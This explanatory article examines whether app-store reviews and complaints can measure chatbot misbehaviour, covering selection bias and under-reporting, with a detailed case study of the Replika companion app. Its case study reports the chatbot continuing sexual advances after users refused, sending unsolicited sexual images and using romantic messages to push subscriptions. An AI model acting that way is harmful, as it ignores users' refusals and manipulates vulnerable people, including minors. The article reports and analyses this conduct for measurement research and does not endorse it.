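# Are one-star reviews a reliable signal of chatbot harm, and how can recurring misbehaviour be measured from user feedback?

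## What do reviews and complaints record, and what would make them reliable?

When a chatbot behaves badly, some users write an app-store review, post on a forum, press a thumbs-down button or file a report with a regulator. Any user report of bad behaviour, in any channel, is a *complaint*. The most public kind is the *one-star review*, an app-store review with the lowest rating, with or without text that explains it. Companies, researchers and authorities read complaints to learn how chatbots behave outside the laboratory. They mostly look for *recurring misbehaviour*, a defined kind of unwanted conduct that appears across many independent users or conversations. A *signal* is a pattern in complaints that justifies looking for such misbehaviour. It does not prove that the chatbot has a fault or show what causes it.

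Suppose someone gives a companion chatbot one star and writes, "it kept flirting after I said no." This review is fictional, but it resembles real complaints about the companion app Replika in Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023). An investigator learns from it that the flirting displeased one account holder enough to post, that this person remembers refusing and the flirting continuing afterwards, and, from the date the store adds, when the review was posted.

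The investigator does not have the chatbot's words or the user's, so "no" might mean a flat refusal or a change of subject. The user might have picked a romantic setting earlier, started a role-play, or done neither. The flirting could have lasted three messages or three weeks. The review also doesn't give the user's age, the model behind the app that day, or how the episode affected the user afterwards. Reviews this vague are common. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, counted 317 (39.6 percent) that concerned inappropriate conduct but gave too little detail to sort into any pattern or context.

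### The channels, and who can read them

According to Google's *How to rate & review apps, games & books*, anyone who has installed an app can give it a star rating without writing any text, but nobody can post a review from a work or school account. This excludes people who use the chatbot only through an employer or a school. A low rating without text shows that a user was displeased but not why, so a price rise, a crash and an unwanted advance from the chatbot all look the same. The public sees an average and a bar chart, while developers can break the ratings down by country, language, app version and device, according to Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*.

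The average rating is also a poor record of a chatbot's past behaviour. Google gives more weight to recent ratings. Apple lets developers reset the summary rating when they release a new version, although the written reviews remain, according to Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses*.

Written reviews are public. According to Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store*, anyone can see the reviewer's name, picture and past edits, and the developer can also see their language, country and device. Each user gets one rating per app on Google Play and can change it at any time. On the App Store, a new review replaces the old one, according to Apple's *Ratings and reviews overview*. A count of reviews is therefore a count of people's latest opinions. Someone whom the chatbot pestered on thirty evenings adds only one review to the count, and a user who becomes less angry and changes the rating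 to four stars is no longer counted among the one-star reviews. Google's analysis tools offer limited help with complaints about what a chatbot says to people, because the common topics they use to sort reviews, such as design, privacy, speed, stability and usability, do not include one for it.

When a user presses a thumbs button beneath a chatbot's reply, the company gets the conversation itself, which a review lacks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may use the whole conversation for training even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Outsiders can't see this feedback. A thumbs-down may mean that the reply was offensive or only that it was wrong. Anthropic also removes the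 user's identity before using the feedback and does not combine it with that user's other conversations, so its staff would presumably struggle to tell whether ten thumbs-downs came from ten people or one.

On public forums, anyone can read a post, and the author can attach screenshots and answer questions. The Replika forum on Reddit had almost 58,000 members when Vice reported on it in 2023. But membership is a bad denominator for complaint rates, because many users never join and members can stay long after deleting the app.

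Formal complaints go to an authority such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Its Consumer Sentinel database received 6.5 million reports about all kinds of business in 2024, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024*. Only law-enforcement agencies have access to the database. The public gets totals and, occasionally, texts that a journalist has requested. One such request, the basis of FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, produced about 200 complaints against AI companies. The raw texts in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) show that a formal complaint can contain much more detail than a review. One complainant numbers the allegations about data retention and asks for an investigation of each, and another dates a change in ChatGPT's shared links to late July 2025. Such detail makes a complaint easier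 to check but doesn't show that anyone has checked it, and the FTC does not respond to each complaint.

### Four things a report may have to prove

People cite complaints as evidence that a behaviour happened at least once, that it recurs, that it has a certain prevalence, or that it caused harm. Evidence that is enough to support one of these claims is usually not enough to support the next.

A single authentic record, ideally the full conversation, is enough to show that something happened once. But it can be unclear what the record shows. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT, in a conversation after a son's funeral, had "confessed" to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The complainant deleted the conversations but kept screenshots, according to FedScoop. Screenshots of the confession would show that ChatGPT said it had made such a joke, but not that it had made one, because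 chatbots can give false accounts of their own conduct.

Showing that a behaviour recurs requires several independent records of the same behaviour. Twenty reviews from people who each met the behaviour on their own are much stronger evidence than twenty that followed one viral screenshot. The investigator also needs to define the behaviour in advance. A search for sexual conduct might return both "flirted after a clear refusal" and "was too friendly", and adding them together would make two different complaints look like one recurring behaviour.

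*Prevalence* is the share of users or conversations in which a behaviour occurs. Measuring it requires a *denominator*, the total number of users, conversations or reviews, and some idea of how many cases were not counted. Researchers on consumer fraud have faced this problem for decades. Complaint data "vastly underestimate" fraud because so many victims do not report it, according to Stanford Center on Longevity's *Scope of the Problem* (2016), so researchers mostly use surveys. Survey results also differ, because the surveys use different definitions of fraud, samples, time periods and question wording. Surveys about chatbots would have the same problem. For example, the share of users who met unwanted flirting last week is bound to be smaller than the share who ever met it.

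Showing that a chatbot harmed someone requires evidence of both the injury and its cause. Another complainant in FedScoop's sample told the FTC that OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model had brought on uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat, and that a psychiatrist had adjusted the person's medication. Medical records could confirm the symptoms and the prescription. To blame the removal, an investigator would have to judge how the illness would have gone without it, which can't be determined from a complaint form. An investigator can establish one person's injury without knowing how common the problem is. Estimating a chatbot's overall harm requires knowing both how common and how severe its effects are, because a rare behaviour that injures people badly may do more damage than a common irritation.

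### From the event to the data point

Between the chatbot's conduct and a row in a researcher's spreadsheet lies a chain of steps, and cases fall out at each of them.

1. A user meets the behaviour.
2. The user notices it. Flirting is hard to miss; a false statement that the user believes is not.
3. The user objects to it. Some Replika subscribers paid for erotic role-play, so the same message could offend one person and satisfy another.
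4. The user blames the chatbot, and the right one. Some complaints in the FTC's files about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, really concerned cryptocurrency services that the complainants had confused with it.
5. The user chooses to report it, in some particular channel.
6. The channel publishes the report, or at least keeps it.
7. An investigator finds it.

The fifth step depends heavily on the channel. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys of fraud victims from 2005, 2011 and 2017, and found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45 percent of instances. Only 4.8 percent of victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes consumer complaints, so counting only those complaints would miss most of the victims who complained to somebody. Fraud victims have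 usually lost money, so these percentages may not apply to people offended by a chatbot, but a gap between channels is likely there too.

Google's moderation particularly affects reviews that report sexual misconduct. Google bars sexually explicit content and obscene language from reviews, and removes violations using automated and human review. A user who quotes the chatbot's worst message, the best evidence available, therefore risks having the review removed, while a milder description such as "It kept flirting after I said no" stays up.

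The last step depends on the investigator's methods. For *What Users Value and Critique* (2025), Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues collected about 3.9 million Google Play reviews of 292 apps with AI features. They dropped reviews that had fewer than five words or were not in English, which left 2.2 million. The length rule would have kept the invented seven-word review but dropped "Creepy. Uninstalled." They then used a language model, the type of AI system that powers chatbots, to pick out the reviews that discussed AI features, which left 894,000.

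A classifier's *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of all relevant items that it finds. Chhetri and colleagues' test set included 128 reviews that human annotators agreed were about AI features. The model identified 122 of them, a recall of 95 percent. It also extracted 213 opinions about particular features from these reviews, and two human checkers accepted 196 of them, a precision of 92 percent. Both figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat, because the researchers had removed the reviews on which their annotators disagreed from the test set.

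Reports can also describe events that never happened. A rival may post a fake review, or a user may misremember. Google holds new reviews for around 24 hours to check for suspicious activity, which should catch some fakes but can do little about honest mistakes.

### Why equal counts can hide unequal problems

The *reporting rate* is the share of people affected by a behaviour who report it in a given channel. If every report is genuine and reaches the investigator, then:

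**expected complaints = users × share affected × reporting rate**

Take two apps with a million users each.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share affected | 1% | 0.1% |
| People affected | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected complaints | 10 | 10 |

App A has ten times as many affected users, but the expected number of complaints is the same for both apps, so ranking them by expected complaints would produce a tie. ("Expected" means the average over many repetitions. With a mean of 10 and users who report independently, an actual count of 6 or 14 would be ordinary.) Dividing complaints by users does not help, since both apps have a million users. Telling the apps apart requires their reporting rates, which neither store displays.

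The same problem arises with real figures. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Suppose, contrary to fact, that the roughly 200 FTC complaints FedScoop obtained were all about a single ChatGPT behaviour. A reporting rate of 0.1 percent would imply 200,000 people affected, or about 0.03 percent of users, while a rate of 0.001 percent would imply 20 million, or nearly 3 percent. The complaints give no reason to prefer either rate. The denominator is also wrong, because the 700 million users are worldwide and the FTC is an American agency.

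### What makes evidence anecdotal

It is more useful to distinguish anecdote from data by how the investigator got the case than by how trustworthy its source is. An *anecdotal report* is a case that somebody chose to report. A *systematic evaluation* examines cases that the investigator selected by a rule, such as every thousandth conversation, whether or not anything went wrong in them. By this definition, a sworn statement from a careful witness with a full transcript is anecdotal, but it can still be excellent proof that the event took place.

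Voluntary reports are open to *selection bias*, the error that arises when the people or cases observed differ systematically from those not observed. Collecting more reports does not remove it. The FTC says its 6.5 million reports are unverified and do not come from a consumer survey. Anderson reported that the FTC designed a survey of fraud partly to find out whether the complaints in Sentinel represented what consumers experience, and partly to learn about people at risk who may never complain.

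Selection can affect which problems an authority sees, as well as how many. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, Raval found substantial selection in who complains to Sentinel, and found that lenders, debt collection and cars account for a much larger share of complaints from heavily black areas. If people in those areas complain less than others, national totals will understate those problems, and officials may miss them entirely. An investigator could likewise miss a chatbot fault that mainly affects teenagers, or people who write in a language the investigator has filtered out.

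The rule for selecting reviews also has to fit what the investigator wants to measure. Chhetri and colleagues applied fixed rules to millions of reviews, and one of the topics they extracted, "AI Misbehavior", covers 25,974 of them, about 2.9 percent of the reviews that discussed AI features. This figure is a share of reviews, so the share of users who encountered misbehaviour could be far higher or lower. The topic also mixes AI that misbehaves with AI that does not work.

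## What did the one-star reviews of Replika show?

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched the app Replika in 2017 and marketed it as an "AI companion who cares". In early 2023, a free account officially offered only friendship, while a $69.99 Pro subscription unlocked flirting, sexting and erotic role-play, according to Vice. From 2017 on, reviewers complained that the chatbot made unsolicited sexual advances. Journalists, an Italian regulator, a team of academics and a witness before the US Congress later used such complaints as evidence. The complaints supported some of their claims well but gave almost no support to others.

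### From the first complaints to the restriction

*AI-induced sexual harassment*, by Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi of Drexel University, found complaints about sexual conduct in Replika's Google Play reviews from the app's first year. Longer accounts also predate the press coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists a 2021 essay, "My Replika Keeps Hitting on Me", by a user who had downloaded the app in March 2020.

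Vice had published its report by 12 January 2023, when the blog We Hunted the Mammoth discussed it in *My AI companion is sexually harassing me, users complain* (2023). Vice found that Replika's reviews on Apple's App Store were mostly positive, but dozens of people had given it one star and said that it flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages. Users had complained about this for almost two years, yet many of the one-star reviews were from January 2023.

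Vice's reporter also used the app for about a month. Before the reporter paid for anything, with the relationship still on the default "friend" setting, the chatbot flirted aggressively and asked for romantic role-play several times. The reporter saw the behaviour firsthand on a setting where it should have been least likely, though this doesn't confirm any particular review. The reporter was looking for the problem and had a single account, so the test can't show how many other free users had the same experience.

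The cluster of recent reviews could have several causes, including advertising. Within the previous year, Luka had started running openly sexual advertisements on Instagram and TikTok, and Futurism suggested that the rush of reviews might coincide with them. Advertising can change who downloads an app and what they expect, so complaints could rise even if the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

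On 2 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) drew partly on tests that journalists had run and partly on the authority's own checks. The Garante had "established" that sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that Replika did not block users who said they were underage. It went no further than "taking note" of app-store reviews in which several users complained of sexually inappropriate content. The violations it alleged concerned data protection, such as an inadequate privacy policy and no legal basis for processing children's data, so the order is not an official finding that the reviews were true.

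The order also did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play. Luka blocked access from Italy and, around the same time, switched off sexual chat for paying users elsewhere. Accounts of its reasons differ. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* presents the change as a response to complaints that the chatbots came on too strong, and Namvarpour and colleagues as a response to the Italian order. According to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Vice on 17 February that the original idea had been platonic companionship.

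Many subscribers were upset, and Luka partly reversed the change. By 31 March it had told the Garante that only people who had been active users on 1 February could have sexual conversations, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The Garante suspended its order in June 2023 on several conditions, including that Luka plan a way for users to flag individual replies as inappropriate so that the chatbot would not repeat them. Luka reported in July that it had built this. The Garante later fined the company 5 million euros, as it announced in *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*, and Luka appealed.

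### How 154,315 reviews became 800

Namvarpour and colleagues started with English-language Google Play reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. They narrowed them down in four steps.

| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| All English reviews collected | 154,315 |
| Remove 51,730 reviews shorter than 6 or longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words) | 102,585 |
| Keep reviews that a sentiment classifier labelled negative | 35,105 |
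| Keep reviews that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, flagged as relevant | 1,040 |
| Remove 240 that human readers rejected | 800 |

The human readers accepted 77 percent of the reviews GPT-3.5 had flagged, which is its precision. They could not add relevant reviews that the model had missed, so the count of 800 is incomplete.

The length limits removed a third of the reviews. The lower limit makes sense, because a review of three or four words rarely describes an incident. The upper limit may have excluded some of the best evidence, since a review that explains which settings the user had chosen, what they told the chatbot and how it replied can easily exceed 68 tokens.

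The sentiment classifier sorted reviews by their text, not their star rating, so the 800 reviews are not strictly one-star reviews. The sample could include an angry three-star review and miss a one-star review that joked cheerfully about the flirting. One review in the sample begins "It's good" and then asks for the swearing and sexual abuse to stop. Selecting by text catches such mixed opinions, but readers can't calculate from the study what share of Replika's one-star reviews concerned sexual conduct.

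### What the reviewers described

Two annotators independently labelled a random tenth of the 800 reviews, discussed their disagreements and refined the label definitions. They did this three times, with a new sample each time. In the last round, their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 depending on the label, measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. One annotator then labelled the remaining reviews alone, so the smaller differences between the counts below deserve little weight.

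| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite the user's refusal or discomfort | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Romantic or sexual messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual messages unusually early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
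| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to place | 317 | 39.6% |

The counts add up to 880 because a review could get more than one label. Excluding the 317 vague reviews, 37 percent of the remaining 483 described advances that persisted. The researchers also labelled reactions and concerns. For example, 111 reviewers worried about privacy or about minors using the app, and 21 identified themselves as minors. Nobody can confirm that those 21 were minors, and other minors may have posted without mentioning their age.

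The strongest evidence in these reviews is their details. One reviewer chose the "brother" setting specifically to avoid advances and reported getting them anyway. Others described the same odd sequence: the chatbot sent a blurred sexual picture, then the app offered a subscription to reveal it. One of them said the offer came at the seventh message of the first conversation. People who simply disliked the app would be unlikely to invent this sequence independently. Some may have read each other's reviews, but the match is still good evidence that the behaviour recurred.

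Reviewers were less reliable when they explained what they had seen. Several reported that the chatbot claimed to be watching them through their phone's camera, and some concluded that Luka's employees were typing the messages. Namvarpour and colleagues think the camera claims were probably hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. So a reviewer can report the chatbot's message correctly and still be wrong about why the chatbot sent it.

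The reviews also can't show why the chatbot behaved this way, and different complaints may have different causes. A blurred picture followed by a subscription offer looks like a sales feature that Luka designed. Flirting that continues after a refusal could come from the model's training, its poor memory or the instructions Luka gave it. In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Razi blamed training the model on customers' own conversations. This is plausible, because Luka told the Garante that it refined its model with snippets of conversations and with users' reactions to replies, such as "love" and "offensive". But the explanation only works if users who enjoyed the flirting influenced the model more than users who objected, and the reviews contain no evidence of that.

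The researchers reworded the reviews quoted in the study so that nobody could find the reviewers with a search engine. This protects people who wrote about something embarrassing, but it also prevents outsiders from looking up the original reviews. *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (Martone, 2025), prepared for a congressional subcommittee hearing on harms from chatbots, presents one of the reworded reviews in quotation marks as an "alarming account from a user". The account presumably reflects what a reviewer reported, but its wording is at least partly the researchers'.

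The study did not check the reviews against the conversations they describe. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) analysed 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations from 10,149 users, and harassment is one of its six categories of harmful behaviour. Its findings make the general claim that Replika harassed users more credible, but they can't verify the 800 individual reviews.

### The timing of the complaints

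Namvarpour and colleagues also plotted the share of each month's reviews that complained of sexual harassment, which ranged from 0 to 2.97 percent. This is presumably the share of all reviews, not only negative ones. The 800 reviews make up only 0.5 percent of all the reviews collected, so the peak is far above average. If it were the share of negative reviews only, the peak would be only slightly above the average of 2.3 percent for the whole period.

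The peak almost certainly came in December 2022. In one passage of their April 2025 preprint, the researchers date it to December 2023, which must be a slip because their data ended in October 2023. The same passage places the peak just before the press took up the subject, which happened in January 2023, and elsewhere they match the highest share to a product change in December 2022.

This date matters because it puts the peak before Vice's report. Whatever the report did to later reviews, it cannot have produced the peak.

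The product change was an extension of Replika's selfie feature. Around September 2022, Luka let the chatbots send users selfies, though at first only female avatars could send erotic ones, and complaints surged. In December it added erotic selfies from male avatars, and complaints reached their highest share. These dates come from a user-compiled update log, so they may be slightly off. The link is still fairly convincing, because complaints about unwanted photos were especially common in the months before February 2023.

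The researchers' explanations for earlier changes are weaker. They say that Replika probably used fewer scripted replies after adopting more sophisticated OpenAI models in 2020, and that complaints rose at the same time. They then suggest that its later move from GPT-3, one of these models, to a less constrained in-house model may have contributed to a rise. Either change could have mattered, but with so many updates to choose from, a researcher could find one near almost any rise. The pandemic also brought Replika many new users in the same period, and they may have used it differently.

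The share of harassment complaints fell significantly after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, as one would expect if the sexual features had been causing them. But the share could also have fallen because other complaints increased. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 reviews in a month concern harassment, or 3 percent. If another 1,000 people then post reviews to protest against the restriction, the share drops to 1.5 percent even though the number of harassment complaints is the same. Monthly counts of harassment complaints would help to distinguish between these explanations, as would the same counts for a companion app that had changed nothing.

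Complaints about the loss of sexual chat are common on Reddit. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of posts about romance with chatbots, classifies 665 posts (20.2 percent) as being about risky and undesired behaviour. These include posts from people whose companions suddenly became sexually aggressive and from people who missed the sexual responses they were used to. If a restriction stopped the unwanted advances, the total number of these posts might not change, because complaints about lost sexual chat could replace complaints about the advances.

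### How shares of reviews became shares of users

Of the 800 reviews in the study, which the researchers selected because they complained of sexual harassment, 22 percent described a persistent disregard for the user's boundaries, 13 percent an unwanted photo exchange and 11 percent an attempt to manipulate the user into upgrading. In its press release, Drexel University presented these figures as shares of users, writing that "22% of users" had experienced the disregard for boundaries. According to the release, Replika has more than 10 million users, so 22 percent of them would be at least 2.2 million people, while the study contains 177 reviews that describe such an experience.

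The 177 make up about 0.1 percent of all 154,315 reviews, but this is still a share of reviews, so it is no better as an estimate of prevalence.

The release also dates the photo feature to 2023, but the study dates it to September 2022. A reader relying on the release would conclude that the feature arrived after complaints had peaked, and would miss the best evidence that the feature and the complaints were connected.

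Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* handled the numbers better, reporting about 800 cases in which "users said" the chatbot went too far, out of more than 150,000 reviews. But its headline presents the users' allegations as a finding of the study. Neuroscience News' *AI Companion Chatbots Linked to Rising Reports of Harassment and Harm* repeats much of the Drexel release. The study found that reports about Replika fell after the restriction, although reports about companion chatbots in general may well have been rising.

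Namvarpour and colleagues write in their abstract that users "frequently experience" unsolicited sexual advances, but a collection of complaints can't show how often this happens. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that people tend to share negative experiences publicly, so the data may overrepresent them. They recommend studying positive and neutral feedback as well. The reviews didn't include users' gender, age or cultural background, so the researchers couldn't compare how different groups experienced the chatbot. They also considered the reviews too short to reveal deeper psychological effects or long-term harm, and suggested diary studies instead. Still, some reviewers reported panic attacks or trauma, which is enough reason to investigate.

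The limitations section doesn't discuss the lack of transcripts or the relevant reviews that the classifiers may have missed. It recommends studying other companion chatbots, which *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) has since done. Reviewers of the apps in that study, including Replika, complained most often about poor performance, especially chatbots forgetting what users had told them. Complaints about erotic content particularly concerned an app called Linky.

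## Who writes a one-star review, and what else makes the count rise?

The Replika study used reviews that people had chosen to post. This is *self-selection*, a form of selection bias in which people decide whether to be included in the data, and it affects which experiences appear in reviews. News coverage, rating prompts and store moderation can also change the number of one-star reviews, even when the chatbot's behaviour stays the same.

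### Why ratings collect at the extremes

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. About half gave five stars, about 20 percent gave one star, and two, three and four stars got roughly 10 percent each. This makes a bar chart of the ratings J-shaped, with a small hook at one star and a tall stem at five.

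To test whether customers simply love or hate most products, the researchers asked 66 students to listen to a music CD and rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. Of the 60 who did, only about 10 percent gave it one or five stars, compared with more than 60 percent of the people who had reviewed it on Amazon. One-star ratings made up 7 percent of the students' ratings and 17 percent of those on Amazon.

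Hu and colleagues attribute the J shape to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which adds five-star reviews, and buyers with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews than buyers with moderate ones. The experiment can't separate the two, because the students had not bought the CD. It also covers only one product, and 7 percent of 60 students is four people. People can try a free chatbot without buying it, so the first kind of self-selection is probably weaker for chatbots than for CDs.

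Much larger data support the second kind. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) analysed over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Ratings clustered at the extremes on most platforms, but less so on those where people reviewed many products. On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for frequent reviewers of the same restaurants.

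The same paper also includes an experiment with 149 students. Some had to review the last restaurant they had visited, while the others chose one they had already reviewed or would be most likely to review. The first group mostly gave four stars, while the second group's ratings clustered at the extremes. A parallel experiment with books gave the same result. None of the 25 platforms was an app store, but the same self-selection should occur there, since few people are likely to review every app they install.

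Neither study could observe what customers who wrote no review thought. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) used a hotel group's private satisfaction ratings from 389,789 guests, whether or not they later wrote a public review. The group had asked a random quarter of them to write one. Of the guests it did not ask, 5 percent gave a private rating of 4 out of 10 or lower, but these highly dissatisfied guests made up 10 percent of the unasked guests who wrote a review.

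The coefficients of Karaman's statistical model can be converted into the chance that a guest wrote a review on the hotel group's website:

| Private rating | Chance of a review if not asked | Chance of a review if asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

When nobody had asked for a review, the angriest guests were more than six times as likely to write one as guests who had rated their stay 7. Yet more than 98 percent of the angriest guests wrote nothing on the site, although some may have complained elsewhere. The reviews therefore overstated the share of guests who were angry but greatly understated their number. Both errors are likely in an app store too. The share of one-star ratings will probably be higher than the share of unhappy users, and the number of complaints will be lower than the number of people affected.

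### How much goes unreported

Drug safety offers the best measurements of under-reporting. Doctors and patients can report a suspected adverse reaction, meaning a harmful effect of a medicine, to a national authority, but much as with app reviews, most reports depend on somebody choosing to make them. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed studies in which researchers had looked for reactions intensively, for example by monitoring hospital patients. Across these studies, the median share of reactions that had never reached the reporting system was 94 percent.

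At that rate, each report stands for about 17 reactions, but reporting rates vary too much to multiply every count by 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes two studies that found very different rates even among severe skin reactions to drugs. In Canada, the national programme received reports of only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction, over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the reactions of 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. To estimate the total number of cases, an investigator would need to multiply the Canadian reports by 25 and the Australian ones by about 1.4.

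The Canadian figure also shows that people can fail to report even a life-threatening event. Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 95 percent in five hospital studies of more serious reactions, and 85 percent in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. The lower rate in the second group suggests that people report more when they already know what to look for.

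The later review *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) covered 13 studies of patients. In ten of them, patients did not recognise the reaction, did not know that they could report it or did not know how. In six, patients were complacent, mostly in believing that only safe drugs reach the market, and in six they found reporting too much work or put it off. In the three studies that linked reporting to education, better-educated people were more likely to report.

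Health professionals under-report for similar reasons. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and what they knew and believed.

These percentages don't transfer to chatbots. A star rating takes seconds, while a drug report requires medical details, so chatbot users might report more often. But some drug reports come from clinicians who see many patients and know the reporting system, and app stores have no equivalent. To measure a reporting rate for chatbots, researchers would need an independent count of incidents to compare with the reviews, as the drug researchers had.

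### Who is missing from chatbot reviews

Some groups, such as children, are probably even less likely to write reviews than the average unhappy user. Children may use a parent's phone, or a school account that can't post reviews on Google Play. They may also fail to recognise misconduct, as patients in Costa and colleagues' review failed to recognise a reaction. A parent who discovers the conversation might write a review instead, but only about the part they have seen.

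If a chatbot contributes to a user's death, the user cannot report it, and the app's reviews may contain no trace of the case. Relatives might complain to a regulator or go to court if they can get into the account and find the conversations. Users whom a chatbot has persuaded of something false have no reason to complain while they still believe it. They may even leave five stars, as some users do when they like a harmful behaviour.

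Others probably stay silent out of shame. Someone who sent intimate photos to a chatbot, or lost money by following its advice, may not want to say so in public. Many people who dislike an app delete it without leaving a review, and a count of deletions can show how many people left but not their reasons.

The absence of these groups affects estimates of severity as well as frequency. A collection may contain hundreds of reviews from irritated users and none from the people the chatbot harmed most. Investigators have to look for the missing cases through other sources, such as relatives, clinicians, schools and interviews with former users.

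### What critical reviews of AI apps are about

Most critical reviews of AI apps are unrelated to harm. Chhetri and colleagues sorted the negative remarks in 894,000 Google Play reviews into 15 topics. Ten of those topics appear below, with the number of reviews that mention each.

| Topic of the complaint | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Scanning faults | 62,598 |
| Voice and audio | 38,999 |
| Language support | 37,549 |
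| Wrong mathematics | 36,353 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answers | 32,040 |
| Price and restricted access | 31,927 |
| Poor understanding or explanation | 29,450 |
| Usage limits | 26,359 |
| Ineffective or misbehaving AI | 25,974 |
| Content filters and censorship | 19,582 |

Ineffective or misbehaving AI ranks only ninth of the 15 topics by number of reviews. Chhetri and colleagues rank topics by the number of distinct phrases reviewers used, which makes scanning, price and access, and poor understanding the largest. By number of reviews, price and access ranks sixth and poor understanding seventh. By either measure, an analyst who counts one-star reviews without reading them will mostly count malfunctions and commercial complaints.

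Complaints about filters and censorship could also mislead an analyst. Many presumably come from people who wanted the AI to be less restrained, so a company that made its chatbot safer by tightening its safeguards could receive more bad reviews as a result.

The figures cover negative remarks in reviews with any number of stars, so the mix in one-star reviews could differ. The 292 apps also include homework solvers, photo editors and translation tools, which explains why scanning faults rank first. Reviewers of companion chatbots, which don't scan anything, would complain about other things.

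In this study, 41,499 reviews both praised and criticised the AI features. One reviewer called an assistant "outstanding" but warned that it sometimes got simple maths and well-established facts wrong. Collecting only one-star reviews would probably miss most such complaints.

### The ChatGPT surge of February 2026

At the end of February 2026, one-star reviews of ChatGPT multiplied within days, though no evidence suggests that the chatbot had changed. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On Friday 27 February, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI then announced a deal with the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) to use ChatGPT in classified environments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises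 questions about AI readiness* dates the announcement to Friday, while the market-research firm Sensor Tower dates it to Saturday.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published Sensor Tower's figures for ChatGPT's ratings in Apple's App Store. One-star reviews rose 775 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, a further 100 percent on Sunday, and another 480 percent on Monday, to more than 5,000.

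A rise of 775 percent adds 7.75 times the original amount, so Saturday's level was 8.75 times Friday's. Sunday's was double that, or 17.5 times Friday's, and Monday's was 5.8 times Sunday's, or about 101.5 times Friday's. If all the percentages cover the same store and country, working backwards from 5,000 reviews on Monday gives the approximate daily numbers.

| Day | Rise from the day before | Multiple of Friday's level | Approximate one-star reviews |
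|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | | 1 | 50 |
| Saturday 28 February | 775% | 8.75 | 430 |
| Sunday 1 March | 100% | 17.5 | 860 |
| Monday 2 March | 480% | 101.5 | 5,000 |

The percentages are so large partly because the starting level was low. Fifty one-star reviews a day is very few for an app of ChatGPT's size, so a few hundred angry people were enough to produce Saturday's headline figure.

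More use of the app can't explain the surge, because the number of people in the United States who used ChatGPT on a given day fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. If the reviews were also American, one-star reviews per active user rose even faster than the raw count, to about 10 times Friday's level on Saturday and 21 times on Sunday. Dividing by the number of users, normally a sensible precaution, makes the misleading signal stronger here.

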